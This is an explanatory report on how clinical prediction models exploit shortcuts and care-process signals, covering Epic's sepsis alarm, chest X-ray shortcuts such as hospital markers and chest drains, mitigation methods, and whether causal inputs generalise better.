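The most widely studied model that relies on clinicians' suspicion is a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of American hospitals. Hospitals want such alarms because early antibiotics save lives. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. This version was a regularised logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

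One input to a sepsis model was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so this input raised the scores of many patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis they found.

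The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic disputed the study and emphasised these patients, whom staff would otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Catching them could make the alarm worth having, but it took nearly 7,000 alerts.

Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the disagreement to Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes. But results were also poor outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients.

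### Did the alarm come before the doctor?

The 2021 study counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, namely an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

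They analysed 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score before a cut-off. They then moved the cut-off:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

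The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, or about chance, when the researchers counted only the hours before a blood culture was ordered (last row). The same model at the same hospital can look strong or useless depending on which hours the researchers count, which probably explains some of the disagreement between published validations.

The drop in AUROC for Epic's model doesn't show that it only copied the doctors, because predicting sepsis earlier, with less data, is hard for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The difference between this drop of 0.09 and the Epic model's drop of 0.15 is 0.06, a rough estimate of how much more Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions.

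The method may also have put both models at a disadvantage, because the researchers appear to have counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis. Half of these patients stayed longer than 86 hours, enough time for about 258 scores, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, enough time for about 15. If so, patients without sepsis had far more chances to reach a high score, which could explain why one AUROC fell below 0.5.

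### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic also adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

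*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture were counted, the new version's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan, the lowest-scoring site, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80, whereas the old version's AUROC had dropped sharply in the earlier Michigan study.

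Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89. This did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. They report no significant degradation before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed, which could account for part of the drop.

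Dutta and colleagues report that the new version still uses some care-process inputs, including medication administration, procedures and nursing assessments. A model can therefore use such inputs and still predict sepsis before clinicians act. Measuring its accuracy before the first order tests this better than reading its list of inputs.

The alarm is still imprecise. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged at the four health systems had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy the threshold used at another.

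The outcome itself also depends on what clinicians did. Both studies tested the model using the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if an organ is failing and clinicians suspect an infection. In the record, suspicion appears as an order for a culture together with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated does not count as a case, as Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge. Even a model without care-process inputs would therefore learn partly to predict what clinicians will suspect.

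The time of onset may also be later than when clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3. The median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before onset. Clinicians answering a survey are probably more alert than those on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller. But a warning that comes before the official onset may still come after a good doctor would have started treatment.

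### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once clinicians see a model's predictions, they change what they do, and the records no longer show what would have happened without the model. This can make the model look worse or better than it is.

A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 patients with a 20% risk of death. Staff give them all extra treatment, and 5 die instead of 20, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of four. If the developer retrains it on these records, it learns that such patients have a 5% risk, as in the asthma problem, but here the model's own alarm prompted the treatment that lowered the death rate. Staff then stop giving such patients extra treatment, and 20 of the next 100 die.

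A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A sepsis alarm can also make its own prediction look correct, without affecting the patient's health. The alarm leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the record then shows a case that the model appears to have predicted.

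Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, because the new version was already sending alerts. As reassurance, they point out that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But the earlier rate may already have included cases that the old alerts created, which makes the stable rate less reassuring. Running both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The Mass General Brigham study avoids the problem because no clinician saw the scores, and its AUROC of 0.89 is within the range at the other four health systems, which suggests that the inflation was not large.

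Inputs that record clinicians' actions can create a feedback loop. Suppose a model raises an alert, a nurse responds by ordering a lactate test, and the model takes that order as an input. The score rises again, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. Lasko and colleagues warn of feedback loops when a model uses clinicians' decisions to test as predictors.

Billing can create another loop. A podcast transcript from This Week Health describes how coders may prompt a physician to sign off on a sepsis diagnosis to maximise payment, even if the physician neither diagnosed nor treated sepsis. Retraining a model on these codes would count the diagnosis as a correct prediction. The podcast gives no data on how often this happens, but the first version of Epic's model would have been exposed to this problem because it defined sepsis using billing codes.

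### The case for keeping these signals

Several researchers argue that developers should use care-process signals instead of trying to remove them. Agniel and colleagues point out that a test ordered at 4 am reflects a physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which appears nowhere else in the coded record. For 127 of the 210 types of test they could analyse in pairs, a model given both the results and the timing of the tests predicted survival better than a model given either alone.

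Lasko and colleagues add that human experts use the same information. Radiologists want to know who ordered a scan and why, and pathologists what led to a biopsy. Lasko and colleagues see no reason to keep a model from using what it can infer about these things. They also expect that removing any non-redundant information will lower accuracy. If unstable patterns are as common in clinical data as they believe, removing all of them could be "disastrous" for performance.

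Little direct evidence exists on the size of that loss. In the Michigan study, the comparison model without clinicians' orders scored only slightly lower than Epic's model when both predicted sepsis before the criteria were met (0.60 against 0.62). But Epic had trained its model on other hospitals' data, while the researchers built theirs for Michigan, so the loss from leaving out the orders may be larger.

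The value of this information depends on who receives the prediction. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture learns nothing from an alarm that the order set off, but a rapid response team covering 300 beds may learn a lot, because it doesn't know which patients the ward staff are worried about. Agniel and colleagues also suggest uses that don't guide a patient's treatment, such as adjusting for how sick patients are when comparing two drugs. For these uses, clinicians' suspicion is one more measure of the patient's condition. The researchers warn, however, that their models might work only at the two hospitals where they built them and would need regular updates as care changes.

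## Can inputs be chosen when the data are images or free text?

Developers can't choose individual inputs when the data are images, and can do so only roughly when the data are text. They can crop an image, delete a section of a note, or change which patients go into the training data. These steps help mainly against shortcuts that someone has already identified and labelled, and people often can't see the shortcuts in a medical image.

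### Why a developer can't prune pixels

A chest X-ray resized for a neural network is often a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers. Each number is an input, but none has a fixed meaning. The same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the lung in the next, so deleting it doesn't remove the same feature from every image. Image models are usually convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image and combine the results, layer by layer, into larger patterns. A shortcut can be any of these patterns, such as a letter in the corner or a faint texture across the whole image.

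Curating images therefore differs from choosing variables. A developer can crop the image to one area, such as the lungs, or mask an area by blanking it out. The developer can also balance the dataset by choosing images so that a suspected shortcut is equally common in patients with and without the disease. The shortcut is still in the images, but it no longer helps the network predict the disease.

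### Pneumonia models that identified the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They tested each version on patients they had held back, and used the Indiana images only for external validation. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

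| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares in the pooled data therefore consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A network can order all of those pairs correctly by recognizing which hospital each image came from. Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861.

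A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Networks could also identify which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray, and disease rates can differ greatly between a ward and an emergency room.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was the cause, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the two hospitals. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the network scored higher on test images from the two hospitals but did not improve in Indiana.

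The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The network trained on both sources also scored highest of the three in Indiana. Pooling the hospitals' data did not make the network worse in this case, but it made the network's score on test data from those hospitals a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere.

### COVID-19 models and the letters on the film

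In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. They usually took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections also separated sick from healthy patients.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a system for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021). Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and their 112,120 negative images came from NIH. The network did very well on held-back images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from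 the same region and research team. The network again did well on images from the dataset it was trained on and badly on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The same problem appeared in simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and in a version that counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the image.

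The researchers then examined which parts of the images the network relied on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows added to published figures and laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. Adding the marker style common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the change was larger than from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

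The networks could also learn real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a second type of network to make negative images look positive, it made the lungs look cloudy, as the infection does. They concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

The study's most important finding for curation is that external validation can miss a shortcut in images, just as it can miss leaked billing codes. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If men are more often infected at both hospitals, a network that relies on sex can pass an external test for the wrong reason.

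Cropping an image to the lungs can remove letters and arrows, which usually lie outside them, but it can't remove differences in contrast, sharpness or noise that also affect the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolates the lungs before classifying them. Its heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the source databases.

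*Mask of Truth* (2025) measured how well networks performed on medical images with parts masked. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays but no sign of them for glaucoma, an eye disease. However, the researchers warn that a network can use the right region and still rely on the wrong feature inside it.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Some shortcuts overlap the organ itself in the image. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. A network trained to detect pneumothorax can therefore score well by finding the tube.

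*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the NIH chest X-rays. Most of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, which is used to treat it. The network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The overall score hides this worse performance on untreated patients, and the patients at risk are those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed.

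The drain is a care-process signal, like the antibiotic order in Epic's sepsis model. A developer can delete "antibiotics" from a list of inputs, but the drain appears in the image as a thin line that may cross the lung at any angle, so there is no single input to delete.

Other researchers have confirmed the pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on two large datasets when the researchers excluded images with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) linked drains to a gap in accuracy between men and women, who have drains at different rates in these datasets. The gap was statistically significant before the researchers balanced the images by drain, but not after.

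Balancing requires knowing which images show a drain, and the NIH dataset doesn't record this. Software can now add such labels with little computation. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that an AI coding agent designed on its own. The detector trained for 30 minutes on one graphics processor and found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. However, according to Pedersen and colleagues, the hand-made labels it learned from cover only patients with a pneumothorax, so this test can't show how well it works on other patients. They used labels from a different detector for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five images they examined in detail showed a drain that the labels had missed.

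Many other differences between images have no label, because hospitals don't record every scanner setting. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on recorded patient data can't detect failures caused by these differences.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Images can contain hidden information that lets a network predict things they should not reveal. In 2024 Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers wrote that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

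The likely explanation is that diet varies with where people live and who they are, and the X-ray gives clues to both. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* names differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the things the networks relied on. One network could even predict the year of the X-ray. (Networks can also recognise a patient's race from medical images, which doctors can't do reliably.)

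Removing these clues had little effect. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when researchers prevent a network from learning one of them, it learns another that it had previously ignored. A developer can at least count the candidate shortcuts in a table, but nobody knows how many remain in an image after one is removed.

The AUROC of 0.73 for predicting beer drinking also makes modest results in other imaging studies harder to interpret. If a study reports an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting a disease that radiologists can't see on the images, its network may have detected real signs of the disease or relied on the same mixture of clinic, machine and year.

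### What balancing and disentangling achieve

Researchers have developed many methods to reduce the influence of a known shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compares several of them.

Disentangling means training a network to store the disease and the shortcut separately. In this benchmark, the network reduced each image to four numbers. It had to predict the disease from the first two and the shortcut from the other two, while a penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the pairs. The disentangling methods differ in how they measure that dependence. The simpler alternative was rebalancing, which uses images with rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often during training.

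One of their tasks was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Müller and Berens selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They then tested on the dataset's ordinary test images and on an "inverted" set in which the link ran the other way. A second task was to detect drusen, small deposits in the eye, on retinal scans. Here the researchers created the shortcut themselves by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. The table gives AUROCs:

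| Training method | Effusion, ordinary test | Effusion, inverted test | Drusen, inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Disentangling only (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Disentangling only (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

With standard training, the network was worse than chance at finding effusions once the link between effusions and sex reversed. Rebalancing corrected nearly all of this on the chest X-rays, where the best disentangling methods added a further 0.01, well within the variation between runs. They added more on the retinal scans. On the chest X-rays, the mutual information method took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 for rebalancing.

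Rebalancing did not remove information about the patient's sex from the network. A simple classifier could still guess sex correctly from the two "disease" numbers 67% of the time, compared with 85% after standard training and 54% with the combined method (chance is 50%). The network had mostly stopped relying on this information, but its presence may matter if the developer later retrains the network on unbalanced data.

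These results cover one shortcut that the researchers had chosen and labelled in advance. A 95% link is also extreme, although the early COVID-19 datasets were worse. With weaker links, the methods still helped on the chest X-rays but gave little benefit on the retinal scans. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network may turn to other shortcuts once a developer has dealt with one, as happened with the knees.

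### Finding a shortcut's place in the image

A developer who knew where in an image a shortcut was could mask that region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called OSCAR for locating shortcuts. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as sex.

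For each network, the method makes a heat map of every test image, divides the map into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It takes each square's median rank across the images. If the same squares rank highly for the network under test and the sex network, even after adjusting for the balanced network's rankings, the network under test is probably using the patient's sex. The squares that contribute most to this agreement show which parts of the image it uses to do so.

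On chest X-rays with a very strong link between sex and effusion, the agreement was 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. It fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced, which suggests the method measures what it should. It was also stable across training runs with different random starting points.

Achara and colleagues then used the maps to reduce the influence of the shortcut regions. This worked well on photographs of faces, where the task was to identify blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network and from 17% to 38% with another. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% with the first type and fell slightly with the second.

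The researchers' explanation is that the signs of sex in a chest X-ray are spread over much of the image, partly because breast tissue casts a shadow, while effusions don't always appear in the same place. Masking needs a shortcut that stays in one part of the image. It also needs images that line up with one another, labels for the shortcut and enough balanced data to train the comparison network. A developer who has all that could often use the comparison network instead.

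### Treating a shortcut as a calibration problem

Most methods for mitigating shortcuts change the features that the network learns. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that this targets the wrong part of the network. They instead correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.

Suppose half of the training X-rays show a pneumothorax, and that 75% of these have a drain, compared with 25% of the others. Among images with a drain, 75% show a pneumothorax, and among images without one, 25% do. A model with well-calibrated probabilities has to reflect this, so it starts from a high risk for anyone with a drain and a low risk for anyone without. The correction moves both groups to the same starting rate:

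$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Here π<sub>g</sub> is the share of patients in the group who have the disease and π* is the common rate, for example 50%. If a patient with a drain has a predicted risk of 75%, the odds are 3 to 1. Dividing by the group's odds of 3 gives new odds of 1 to 1, or a risk of 50%. If a patient without a drain has a predicted risk of 40%, the odds are 2 to 3. The group's odds are 1 to 3, so the new odds are 2 to 1 and the new risk is 67%, which now ranks this patient above the one with a drain.

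(In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation data, weighting the patients to the same effect.)

They tested this on chest X-rays in which the drain either matched the diagnosis or contradicted it. A contradiction is a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. One of the networks was a standard convolutional network trained on these images. The other two, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, are foundation models pretrained on large collections of medical images, and the researchers trained only a small final classifier on top of each. The AUROCs were:

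| Network | Drain matches, before | Drain contradicts, before | Drain matches, after | Drain contradicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Before the correction, the standard network relied on drains so heavily that it usually ranked a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung above an untreated patient with a collapsed lung. The correction involved no retraining, so the information about the lung itself must already have been in the network. This is useful to developers who use a pretrained model that they can't alter.

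The results have several limitations, including a test set of only 100 images. After the correction, both foundation models did clearly better on images where the drain contradicted the diagnosis than on images where it matched, which suggests that the correction went too far. Scores on the matching images also fell in every case, so a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs usually occur together would find more untreated patients but see a lower overall AUROC. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they discarded images with uncertain predictions, which a hospital could not do with its patients.

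### Do pretrained image models still take shortcuts?

In Kina and Petersen's tests, pretrained models depended on drains less than the standard network did, but they still depended on them. Kina and Petersen see no reason why pretraining would remove this dependence. If a model can detect a drain and the drain is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, the final classifier will use it.

Pedersen and colleagues studied an older pretrained model, MedCLIP, which learned from chest X-rays and radiology reports. They attached small classifiers to 17 points inside the network and trained them to detect pneumothorax on the NIH images. The AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a far smaller gap than the one in 2019. But the model was overconfident, and its confidence in images with and without drains began to differ in the later layers. Earlier experiments had found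 that networks learn localised shortcuts in those layers. The researchers interpreted these results as a sign of shortcut learning, but the evidence is weak because the gap is small and the drain labels are faulty.

They also found basic errors in the public data. One dataset contained a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease. Removing such images is also curation, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what the network has learned.

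*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers from 2010 to 2024, found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging did not report or test for shortcut learning.

### Hand-built features against learned ones

Developers could avoid some of these problems by measuring a few things on each image and giving the model only those measurements. For example, a drain can't influence a model that receives only the width of the heart. However, this reduces accuracy, often substantially for images.

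The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports a study that used knee X-rays to predict which patients would lose cartilage space in the knee over the next 48 months. On 400 held-out knees, a traditional model using demographic data and standard X-ray measurements had an AUROC of 0.660, a neural network using the image had 0.799, and a model combining both had 0.863. Because the combined model did best, the network had not learned everything useful in the measurements and demographic data. But the test knees came from the same data as the training knees, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the network's lead came from clues about which clinic or machine produced the image.

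*Multimodal model integrating ultrasound and demographic data* (2026) gives the usual argument for learned features. Hand-built features limit a model to what someone thought to measure, and they often require a person to outline the relevant area on every image, which is slow and hard to repeat exactly.

Electrocardiograms offer a cleaner test, because researchers have been designing features for them for decades. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on PTB-XL, a public set of more than 21,000 ten-second recordings. The best convolutional networks reached an average AUROC of about 0.93 across 71 types of finding, while a small neural network given hand-built summaries of the signal's frequencies reached about 0.85. These generic summaries left out the intervals that cardiologists measure, so the gap would probably be smaller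 with the best hand-built features.

These gaps are much wider than the gap between learned and hand-built features on full health records, which was 0.03 or less. The contrast fits Suttaket and colleagues' view that medicine has already done much of the feature engineering in records.

### Choosing inputs in free text

Text is easier to curate than images because people can read it. A developer can remove whole sections, such as the social history, which is removed from the notes in MIMIC-IV, or leave out every note written after a certain hour. A single fact is harder to remove. If a developer deletes the phrase "comfort care", a note may still include details that give a model much the same information, such as that the family has gathered or that staff have stopped taking blood.

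The classic shortcuts matter less for large language models, which aren't trained on one hospital's outcomes, but details that should make no difference can change their answers.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added irrelevant sentences to questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Some sentences used a medical word in a non-medical sense, such as Cancer the zodiac sign. Others mentioned a health condition unrelated to the question. The additions lowered the models' accuracy by up to 17.9%. Neither training a model further on medical text nor letting it look up reference material solved the problem, and both sometimes made the results worse.

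In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written but kept the clinical facts the same. They added typos and extra spaces, made the wording more hesitant or more dramatic, or removed signs of the patient's gender. The four language models they tested, including GPT-4, recommended managing the problem at home 7 to 9% more often after these changes. A patient who writes in a hurry or in a second language could therefore receive different advice from one who writes carefully.

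A list of approved variables would not prevent this, because nobody chose the extra spaces as a variable. A developer could first have a model extract the symptoms, test results and dates into a fixed form, and base the advice only on that form. This would remove the tone and the typing errors, but also anything the form has no field for, and the tone and errors could still affect the extraction.

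Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best available, so their figures are probably too high for the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models do much better on medical exam questions, but they may still change their answers when only the wording changes. A hospital can check this by rewriting a sample of its own messages and comparing the model's answers.

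## Would keeping only causal inputs make a model more reliable?

Keeping only causal inputs usually makes a model less accurate, both on patients like those in the training data and on new groups. It can help when the link between the other inputs and the outcome varies greatly from place to place. It does little to protect a model when a hospital changes its treatments, because a new treatment can change how the causes affect the outcome.

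### Why causes should be more stable

Shortcuts and care-process signals can fail at a new hospital because their link to the outcome depends on local equipment and habits. Causal inputs, which influence the outcome, ought to be more dependable. For example, smoking damages the lungs in the same way whatever scanner a hospital uses.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use lung cancer as an example. Smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss, so both predict a diagnosis. If a country extends screening to more people, doctors find some tumours earlier, in patients who are less ill. Weight loss, an anti-causal input, then becomes a weaker sign of cancer, while the effect of smoking stays the same. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) also treats changes in imaging protocols, patient populations and screening policies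 as interventions on the process that generates the data.

Researchers call the property they are looking for invariance. A set of inputs *S* is invariant if

$$P_{\text{training}}(Y \mid X_S) = P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X_S)$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *X<sub>S</sub>* stands for the values of the inputs in the set. Suppose 3% of 60-year-old smokers at the training hospital develop a disease. If age and smoking form an invariant set, 3% of 60-year-old smokers at the new hospital will also develop it, even if that hospital sees twice as many smokers.

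Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give two assumptions under which the direct causes of an outcome form an invariant set. The data must include all of the direct causes. The new setting may change the inputs in any way, but not the mechanism that turns them into the outcome. Under these assumptions, a model built on the causes has the lowest possible worst-case error across all such changes. This guarantee is only about extreme changes, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that a model that also uses other inputs can be much more accurate when the change is mild.

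### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal inputs help in practice, using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. Eight tasks concern health, and the others include income, unemployment and voting. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people, then tested them on held-out people from those groups and on a group excluded from training.

The researchers sorted the inputs by reading earlier research on each outcome. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. A wider set, which they called "arguably causal", added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often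 change what they eat. In five tasks the researchers also identified anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the outcome, such as heart disease for diabetes.

The health tasks, with the groups and the number of inputs in each set, were:

| Outcome | Training groups | New group | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
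| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | Any insurance except Medicare, or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| More than 3 days in intensive care | Any insurance except Medicare, or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | Other routes of admission | Emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 |
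| High blood lead in children | Income above 1.3 times the poverty line | Income at or below it | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| High use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance only | 218 | 129 | 20 |

The two intensive care tasks with 7,491 inputs use MIMIC-III. Nearly all of these inputs come from repeated measurements such as heart rate. For each measurement and each of 24 hours, the dataset includes the average value, whether staff measured it, and the time since they last did. With help from an intensive care clinician, the researchers chose 20 measurements as arguably causal, which gives 20 × 24 × 3 = 1,440 inputs. Age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight bring the arguably causal set to 1,445 inputs, and the causal set contains only those five.

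The researchers tried up to 23 learning methods on each set of inputs, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network, and trained about 42,000 models for the main results. Models with all inputs were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks, both in the training groups and in the new group. Models with the arguably causal inputs were more accurate than those with only the causal inputs on all 16. On seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

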